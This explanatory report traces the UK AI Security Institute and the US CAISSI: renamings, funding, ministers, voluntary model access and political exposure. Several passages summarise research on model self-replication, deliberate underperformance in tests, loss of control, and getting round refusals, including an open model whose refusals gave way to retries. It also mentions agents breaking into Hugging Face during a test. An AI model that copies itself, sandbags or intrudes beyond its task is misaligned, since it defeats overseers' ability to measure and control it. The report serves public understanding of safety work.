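# Government AI safety institutes, their 2025 reorientations, and how exposed state-run safety research is to political change

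## What government AI safety institutes are and how governments control them

A government AI safety institute is a state body that tests the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches the harm they could do, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the same week of November 2023, around an international AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

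### What the institutes do

Most of the institutes' work is evaluation. Staff give a model a set of tasks, score the results and compare them with those of people or earlier models. In a recent example, the US centre worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, on 600 chemistry questions about topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the aim is to measure "uplift", the help a novice gets from a model beyond what they already know. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best were right about two thirds of the time. They usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale keeps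 the questions private because a model that has seen a test in its training data can score well without having the ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work with more people, and has over 100 technical staff. It compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on hacking tasks. The open models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute also researches ways to reduce AI risks, including alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage when it does not), and gives grants to outside researchers.

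Institutes also advise ministers. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that it believed, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a committee the next day, and the MP Liam Byrne published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives two reasons for a state to do this work itself. Most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where no outsider could check the results. Some tests, such as those related to weapons, also need secret knowledge that only governments have.

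### Testing by consent

Neither body can license a model or ban one. British ministers wrote in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for decisions to release. Three years on, a committee of MPs found that this had not changed: the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), in *Guardrails for growth*, listed the lack of legal powers to demand access to models, and to halt their deployment, among ten gaps in British law. The American position is similar. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of the centre, the standards are voluntary and so are the agreements with companies. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency for measurement and standards, and the centre's parent.)

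Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its developer releases it, happens only when the developer agrees. The developer gives the institute access to the model, the institute's staff test it and report what they find, and the developer decides whether to fix anything, wait, or release it. In Britain, the arrangement began with a pledge by the leading companies to give the institute's predecessor priority access. In 2023 ministers could write only that they would "seek" the same for the institute.

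The US institute has written agreements with AI companies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The work with Scale is instead covered by a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a US agency and a company do research jointly.

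That record is good evidence that companies will cooperate when it suits them, but no evidence of what they will do when it doesn't. The MPs' committee made the same point about Britain, saying that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

### How the two began

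The British body grew out of a taskforce that the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary announced in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* recounts that in its first year it was called the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee that Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October and that the government was publishing its functions that day, 2 November. The taskforce's research team became the core of the institute, which sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on.

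Its first remit matters for everything that came later. The UK government named four subjects for early testing:

- misuse, such as help with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons;
- harm to society, including biased outputs, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions;
- the strength of the safeguards around a model;
- loss of control, where a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists correction.

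Ministers also defined two terms that later became politically loaded. "AI safety" meant understanding and preventing harms of any kind from AI, while "AI security" meant only protecting AI systems from attack. Both were in scope from the start.

The US institute began with an executive order, a directive that a president issues without a vote in Congress. President Joe Biden signed one on AI at the end of October 2023, and within days the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) said in *At the Direction of President Biden* that it would set up the institute inside NIST. The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test emerging risks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then named Elizabeth Kelly its first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina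 Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

No legislature voted to create either body. The British government presented a policy paper to Parliament, which needs no vote. In the United States, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) shows that a House committee was still working in June 2026 on a bill to establish the centre in law. An executive decision can abolish a body that was created by executive decision and has no basis in legislation.

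### Six means of control

A government can abolish a research body or change it more quietly, through its legal basis, funding, appointments, remit, publications and access to companies' models.

An institute's legal basis is the decision that created it. That basis determines what kind of decision can move or close the institute. When Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the UK institute under the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister. By September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, was writing to MPs from the Cabinet Office.

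Governments can control an institute through the conditions on its funding as well as the amount. In 2023 the UK government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. Any later government could use that condition to cut the budget and still claim to have kept the promise.

Governments appoint the people who set an institute's day-to-day priorities. In April 2026 the US centre's director lost the job within days of starting. The Associated Press report, carried by ABC News (2026) as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, also put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget.

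A body's remit is what it must study and for whom. In June 2025, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told the agency's advisers that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to make the institute the AI industry's main point of contact in government (Burkhardt 2025, *NIST Announcements*). The staff stayed inside NIST but now served the industry. A reorientation is any such change in what a body studies or whom it serves, whether or not the body is renamed.

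Governments that control publication can decide whether anyone outside learns the results. By November 2026 the US centre had stopped making its research public, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. A government can also use this control to publicise material, as when Burnham's office released the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) the day after it was dated.

Access to models differs from the others because companies control it as much as governments do. Governments still set some of the terms. When the US centre announced its new partners in May 2026, NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. A company could also withdraw access, or offer less, if it came to distrust the officials it deals with.

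Different people hold these means in the two countries.

| Means of control | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Prime minister and ministers, unless Parliament passes an act | President and Commerce Secretary, unless Congress passes a law |
| Money | Treasury sets departmental budgets; Parliament votes the money; ministers divide it | President proposes; Congress votes the money; the Commerce Department and NIST divide it |
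| Appointments | Prime minister and ministers, for the top posts | Commerce Secretary, under the president |
| Remit | The responsible minister: the technology secretary until July 2026, Cabinet Office ministers since | President by executive order, Commerce Secretary by directive, Congress by law |
| Publication | The parent department; the prime minister's office for advice to the prime minister | The Commerce Department, through NIST |
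| Access to models | Companies, by voluntary arrangement; Parliament could compel it | Companies, by agreement with the centre; Congress could compel it |

The executive has the upper hand in both Britain and the United States, but Congress has more independent control over funding than Parliament does. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so a vote there seldom overturns a budget that ministers want. In the United States, the president's opponents can control Congress, which can fund work the president wants to drop or withhold money from work the president supports. Congressional funding takes two steps. Authorisation permits a body to exist and spend, and appropriation, a separate yearly vote, supplies the money.

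Legislators in both countries can also ask questions. In October 2026 the UK institute appeared before MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, at a hearing that began with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. A committee cannot give the institute orders, but it can embarrass a minister in public, which gives it some influence.

### Three kinds of political change

People who worry about "political change" at these institutes often run together three different events.

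One kind of political change is a change of governing party. Labour, under Keir Starmer, won the British general election of July 2024 and replaced the Conservatives, who had founded the institute. In the United States, Donald Trump, a Republican, replaced Biden, a Democrat, in January 2025. Another kind is a change of leader within a party. Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 with Labour still in government. A leader can also change policy while staying in office. Sunak's taskforce got all three of its names while he was prime minister. The US centre got its latest name in the second year of Trump's term, after the president came to prefer "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

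It is hard to tell whether an institute changed because a new party took power, because a sitting government made a new decision, or because the technology changed. The British institute was renamed seven months after Labour's election, under the prime minister who had won it. That could have been a delayed effect of the change of party or a new decision that a Conservative government might also have made. The American institute was renamed less than five months after the inauguration, which makes the change of party a likelier cause, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. AI models were also changing. An institute may switch subjects because models have suddenly gained new abilities, and from outside this looks much like a response to political pressure.

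The timing of the risk to safety institutes depends on which kind of political change harms them. If it is a change of party, the risk comes with elections, which are held at least every five years in Britain and every four years for the American presidency. If a change of leader is enough, the harm can come in any month. If leaders reverse their own policies, there may be no date on which to expect it.

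Burnham's behaviour is a first hint that a change of governing party need not mean a break in policy towards the institute. In the session that Byrne transcribed, Burnham credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute and called it a "global asset". Moving the institute into his own part of government is a stronger sign than this praise that he values it, and it also leaves fewer people between him and its work.

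A new name does not show that an institute's research changed. To find out which of these events changed the research, and through which of the six means, it is necessary to compare what the staff were testing, funding and publishing before and after each date. The same six means also apply to other organisations that employ safety researchers and decide what they may work on and publish. A university has trustees and donors instead of ministers and a Treasury, and an independent nonprofit must still persuade companies to let it test their models.

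## The United Kingdom renames its institute, February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Keir Starmer's government, announced in a press release and a speech to the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The initials, AISI, stayed the same, and Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later he explained the renaming in a written statement to Parliament and a letter to a committee chair. The institute has published enough, before and after the renaming, for anyone to check whether its work changed.

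### What Kyle announced

In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers tied the new name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle used "security" to mean national security and crime, a much wider sense than the word had in the institute's founding paper.

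Kyle announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. He also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, to assess models' "dual-use" scientific abilities, which could help a drug researcher or a weapons maker.

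In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle went further than the press release. He said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from, and that the results would go to allies and not to the public. He probably had Chinese models in mind, since he had just praised American companies for taking security seriously and had mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek earlier in the speech. He also said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. The press release does not mention loss of control, which misled at least one reporter.

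Kyle put bias and freedom of speech outside the institute's remit, but his wording varied. According to the press release, the institute "will not focus on" them, which sounds like a decision about the future. In his speech, he said the scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", as if they never had. In his written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better fitted "the priorities they have always focussed on". The 2023 list of test subjects had included bias among "societal impacts" but had not included freedom of speech, so on that subject Kyle was ruling out work the institute had not been assigned.

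The government took ten days to say who would look at bias instead. Kyle (2025) then wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that his department was dealing with it through two other programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance concerns how organisations adopt AI safely. As Kyle described them, neither involves testing the most advanced models for bias.

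### Paris, growth and Anthropic

Three days before the Munich speech, the AI Action Summit in Paris ended with a declaration calling for AI that was "inclusive" and "ethical". Sixty countries endorsed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, but the United Kingdom and the United States refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, had told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

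The government had begun the year with an AI Opportunities Action Plan to raise economic growth. Kyle linked the institute to this plan by arguing that businesses will only use AI if they trust it, so work on AI's risks helps it spread. He also said that the institute's tests were not a barrier to selling products in Britain.

In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Another unit in Kyle's department would explore with the company how Claude could improve public services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would also keep working with the institute on evaluating models. The department would therefore be Anthropic's partner while also testing its models for danger.

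### Retreat, clarification or a turn to defence

Many critics saw the change as a retreat. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that researches AI and society. He objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias after committing to tackle such harms through the same institute. He had a good case, because Sunak had promised that the institute would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Birtwistle also pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations.

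Meyer (2025), in the Fortune report *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, suggested that Britain was falling into line with President Donald Trump. The evidence was the refusal in Paris and how closely Kyle's talk of growth matched Vance's. The sequence of events is consistent with this, but no document from the British side gives American pressure as a reason. Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer seemed focused on the danger of AI escaping human control. That was a fair inference from the press release, but Kyle's speech and the research that followed contradicted it.

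The opposite reading was that the government had only described the institute more accurately. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus "from the start has been on security". A stronger argument than his is that universities and charities can study bias in the open, but can't do the weapons tests that need a government's secrets. Deciding what counts as discrimination also draws scientists into party politics, which is risky for a body without a law behind it. Kyle came close to making this point when he told the conference that the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be".

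The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that ministers wanted to use these models in defence. She argued that the models themselves create security risks, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive data from them. She warned that testing "under the banner of security" might be superficial and clear systems that were not ready. On the day of the Anthropic agreement, she called for evaluators to be kept apart from industry partnerships.

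### What happened to the research on bias

The institute had done some bias research. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published a year before the renaming, describes a test of career advice. Staff wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, and varied the teenager's sex and the parents' jobs. A language model, playing the teenager's friend, then recommended a career. The researchers chose careers because biased advice could cost someone real money.

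When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomat as a career 93% of the time and historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. Staff gave figures only for this example, so the experiment shows that a model could steer people by class, but not how often it did. Staff also repeated an earlier study of image generators on newer models and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes remained.

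The same document shows that the institute's focus was already shifting in February 2024, with the Conservatives still in office. Staff wrote that their next studies of social impact would concentrate on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. In October 2024, under Labour, AISI explained "societal impacts" with two examples, neither about bias: whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe. None of the 97 posts on AISI's blog from February 2024 to October 2026 has the word "bias" in its title or summary, including the 25 published before the renaming.

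Kyle was wrong to say that the institute had "always" had the same priorities. He was nearly right that nothing would change, because by February 2025 the institute was already publishing little on bias. The critics had a better point about the future, because after Munich its staff could no longer return to bias when they thought a new model required it, unless a minister changed his mind.

### What the institute kept and what it added

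AISI published its first full research agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, in May 2025. It lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, "societal resilience" and human influence. It also covers research on solutions, namely safeguards, control and alignment. The agenda has no strand on bias or privacy, both of which were on the 2023 list. The main published work compares as follows.

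| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk | Question sets and longer written tasks, such as planning an experiment | The same kinds of test, with some results checked in a laboratory |
| Cyber | Hacking tasks for new models | More than 80 automated tests by May 2025, then attacks on simulated company networks |
| Safeguards | Attempts to get round models' refusals | Stronger attacks, including an automated one against the best-defended systems |
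| Loss of control | Early tests of models acting as agents | Tests of self-replication, a control team, tests for sabotage of safety research |
| Alignment | Outlines of "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe | An alignment team, tests for misaligned behaviour, grants to outside researchers |
| Societal impacts | A bias study and a survey on human-like AI | Studies of persuasion, emotional reliance and AI at work |
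| Crime | Cybercrime, within the cyber work | Fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crime |

The institute's work on loss of control, which Meyer thought had ended, has grown. Within three months of the renaming, the institute had published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers without help. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, models' success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Staff also found that models could deliberately underperform in tests when told to, though they saw no evidence of models trying to do this, or to copy themselves, of their own accord. By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 systems, up from the 16 that Ilott and Leung counted in *Our First Year* in November 2024.

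The criminal misuse team was new, as Kyle had said. Staff and other government experts tested how readily models help criminals by writing requests such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. They reworded the requests many times and put them to a range of models. Another model then graded each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. This measures models' willingness to help more than how useful their help is, because each test was a single exchange and a fraudster would keep asking. The institute's 2026 follow-up, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, measures how far models can help with three complex schemes.

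The agenda describes "societal resilience" as a new activity for 2025, although Kyle announced nothing about it in Munich. The team studies how businesses and individuals use AI, and dangers such as over-reliance, disruption to jobs and faults in essential services. So the institute took on a broad social subject in the same year that a minister narrowed its remit. The agenda also shows that Infosecurity Magazine was wrong to report that the institute would now be devoted to countering cyber threats.

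Khlaaf's objection is harder to check. The agenda leaves out the details of dual-use science, the area in which the defence laboratory is a partner, and staff say that some of their work is too sensitive to publish. The institute was already keeping the details of its methods confidential in 2024. There is more evidence about its independence from industry. It has since signed or extended partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which is the closeness that worried Khlaaf. But it has also reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and in autumn 2026 it published unflattering results about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. These reports make it unlikely that the institute is being lenient with the companies, although outsiders cannot tell what it has held back.

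### The persuasion study

The institute's largest published study of AI's effect on society came out under the new name. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, examined what makes a chatbot good at changing people's political opinions. The team came from the institute and four universities, and included Christopher Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist whom the institute had put in charge of societal impacts a year before the renaming.

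*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a preprint, describes three experiments with more than 76,000 participants. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking with one of 19 models. The researchers told the models to argue for one of 707 positions, using one of eight strategies such as storytelling, moral appeals or giving a lot of information. They then compared the change in ratings with that in a control group who had no such conversation. The models included GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after the Munich speech, so at least some of the experiments took place after the renaming.

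AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that bigger models persuaded better, but further training on examples of successful persuasion mattered more. That training made a small open model as persuasive as much larger ones. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one percentage point. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to persuade did. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that a model making more and more claims may run out of true ones.

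These were survey participants, and the researchers say it is unclear whether people would choose to sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations. For the institute's remit, the subject of the study matters more than the size of the effect. Manipulation had been in the remit since 2023, alongside bias. Ministers had just warned the institute against working on freedom of speech, and it later published a study of how AI changes voters' minds on hundreds of political questions. Two months before the Science paper appeared, the institute had also reported on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters.

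### The open-weight study

AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* falls within the part of the remit that Kyle wanted to stress. It is the source of the estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Defenders have those months to prepare before open models catch up, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users can strip out its safeguards.

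Staff tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could solve to others that require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

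The other test was an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal.

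Staff treat the network result as the weaker of the two because it rests on only a few simulations, none of which has defenders fighting back. They also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. The comparison does not include two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. Its staff do not predict when open models will match them.

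This work follows Kyle's instruction to test models of any origin, but the instruction changed little, since the founding paper had already put openly released systems in scope. The institute published more than Kyle had suggested it would. It measured the gap privately in 2025, in keeping with his remark that ministers could not discuss such results in public, but a year later it released those figures along with new ones.

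### Whether the name or the money explains the changes

The institute could add much of its new work because it had more money. In February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers, roughly a quarter of the technical staff it had in October 2026. With that growth, it could take on crime, control and alignment without giving anything up. Its blog also grew, from about two posts a month before the renaming to about three and a half after it. But money can't explain why bias disappeared from its work, because the institute had studied bias when it was small and could have afforded far more of that research later.

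The renaming explains less of the institute's later work than either side claimed in 2025. The new name came with a criminal misuse team, and a former AI chief from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became interim director later that year, which also fits the change. But alignment research expanded too, though it has little to do with "security" in Kyle's sense. Published work on hacking did rise sharply, but not straight after the Munich speech. All nine of the blog posts with "cyber" in the title date from 2026, a year or more later. Models were improving fast at hacking by then, which is a likelier cause than the renaming.

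Bias is the one subject where politics plausibly made the difference, but the timing complicates that explanation. The institute's interest in bias faded under a Conservative government, the subject was gone from its list of priorities under a Labour one, and it was formally excluded only after Trump had returned to office. Trump's return can't have caused a drift that began a year earlier, but it may explain why Kyle announced the exclusion so prominently, in a speech to an international audience.

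Kyle could make the change in a speech because no act of Parliament defined the institute's purpose. Three months earlier, Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, had welcomed a government plan to give it a basis in law, which they called critical to its power and independence. Kyle did not mention the plan in any of his four accounts of the change.

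## The UK institute since the renaming

By December 2026 the institute had more money than when Kyle renamed it, and it reported to a minister who sat in the cabinet. It still had no statutory basis, and it had learned that autumn how easily someone in Washington could interrupt its work.

### Money and staff

Since the taskforce's first £100 million and Sunak's conditional promise of funding for the rest of the decade, ministers have mostly announced the institute's money as lump sums. Associated Press figures from April 2026 put the institute's budget at about eight times the US centre's $10 million, which implies roughly £60 million a year. The technical staff grew about fourfold between February 2024 and October 2026, when the AI minister put it at a hundred or more experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

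On 24 October 2026 the government allocated the institute £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) gives no period for this sum, although it does for others, such as £23 million over three years for a new AI Economics Institute. If the £120 million comes on top of the existing budget, it would triple that budget if spent in one year, or raise it by about two thirds if spread over three.

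The Budget followed within days and put another £500 million into advanced AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The announcement doesn't say how much of this is for the institute, or whether it includes the £120 million. The £500 million is generous, but because it is pooled, ministers can move money from testing to cyber defence without announcing a cut.

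### The Alignment Project

The institute also pays people outside government to do research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers at universities and nonprofits could apply for up to £1 million per project, and Amazon offered computing time. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, which took the fund to about £27 million, and the first round of grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

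Funding outside researchers spreads the political risk a little. A minister who lost interest in alignment could stop the institute's own team within weeks, but would find it more awkward to break agreements with dozens of research groups, some of them abroad. The minister could still decline to hold another funding round. Some of the money that makes the fund less dependent on the Treasury comes from companies whose models the institute tests.

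### Changes at the top

The institute has had three prime ministers above it and at least three directors.

| Post | Who has held it |
|---|---|
| Prime minister | Rishi Sunak; Keir Starmer from July 2024; Andy Burnham from July 2026 |
| Minister responsible | Michelle Donelan; Peter Kyle from July 2024; Liz Kendall from September 2025; Kanishka Narayan, at the Cabinet Office, since Burnham took over |
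| Chair and vice-chair | Ian Hogarth, chair from the start and still chair at the renaming; Jade Leung, vice-chair from September 2026 |
| Director | Oliver Ilott; Adam Beaumont (interim); Henry de Zoete by November 2026 |

Beaumont, the former GCHQ official, was still interim director in early 2026, according to Wikipedia. De Zoete, the institute's director under the Labour government, previously advised Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, on AI. Narayan was already AI minister under Starmer, and Burnham kept and promoted him.

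Leung's move was the one most likely to affect the science, because she had been chief technology officer and had helped build the research programme. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives "personal circumstances" as the reason she stepped back from that job and from advising the prime minister on AI, and does not suggest a quarrel. She stayed on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

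None of these changes seems to have redirected the research. In October 2025, a month after Kendall replaced Kyle, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the institute was studying cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. AISI describes its own priorities in almost the same words.

Under Burnham, however, the institute has gained a significant role in international technical standards. Narayan announced this in his October speech and promised that the institute would publish a first view that afternoon of the areas that needed progress. The government has an obvious use for that work because it will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The standards work is the clearest case so far of a new leader changing what the institute does, and ministers provided money for it. Whether it draws scientists away from testing will depend on how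 many more the institute can hire with the £120 million.

The reorganisation caused more worry than the people did. Burnham merged most of DSIT into the business department and gave digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS*, 2026). Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the new prime minister had scattered technology policy across government and that experts disagreed about the result. Chi Onwurah, the committee chair to whom Kyle had explained the renaming, warned that the departments inheriting the work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). The institute fared well, since it moved closer to the centre of government. On 30 November, four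 months after Burnham abolished DSIT, the footer of the institute's website still placed it in that department.

### American models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which it withheld from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test the model. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

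Five months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time it had done so (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised this with Burnham in the House of Commons. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the prime minister acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI.

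The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House wanted to make American systems secure before the companies shared the models with partner countries. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter reason, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second model in a month for Anthropic.

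The two reasons have very different consequences. A model that is good at hacking endangers every unpatched system, so a short American head start, lasting until those systems are patched, is defensible. But the companies will remain American, so if their nationality is reason enough, the institute will always come second.

Narayan said on 12 October that the institute would keep its pre-release access to models (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Staff had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November, so the interruption seems to have been brief. On 24 October the government also announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute up to £200 million in computing, credits and technical support, and both promised the lab "trusted access" to models. Ministers appear to have repaired the relationship with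 the companies by deepening it, which makes another interruption less likely but more damaging if it happens.

Access is the only one of the six means of control that a foreign government has used against the British institute. Its use did not result from a British election or change of minister.

### Whether the institute is still fit for purpose

These events added urgency to an argument MPs had been having for over a year. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment about the institute. Lloyd gave the Lords a similar answer that October, when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions. In May 2026, in an exchange published by Westminster Brief, an MP called the reliance on voluntary commitments insufficient.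 The minister again cited rules at the point of use, and added that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 let the government regulate chatbots that the rules had not previously covered.

Point-of-use regulation is poorly suited to a model that does its damage before anyone has deployed it, though it is reasonable for a hospital's scheduling software. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. A House of Commons committee then asked the government, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether it was considering new legal requirements.

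By October, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House, whether the institute was "still fit for purpose". The argument for keeping it is that it keeps Britain in touch with what American and Chinese developers are building, which a regulator without scientists could not do. But as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued, the institute can't require developers to hand over a model or stop a release, as events in September showed.

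Narayan's position, or at least his language, changed within about two weeks. At Labour's conference in late September he said that Britain had in effect already banned "superintelligence", AI that far exceeds human ability. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made training such a model illegal, so he saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is far short of a ban. The models that worry the institute's staff also come from California, where British copyright law has little effect on how companies train them.

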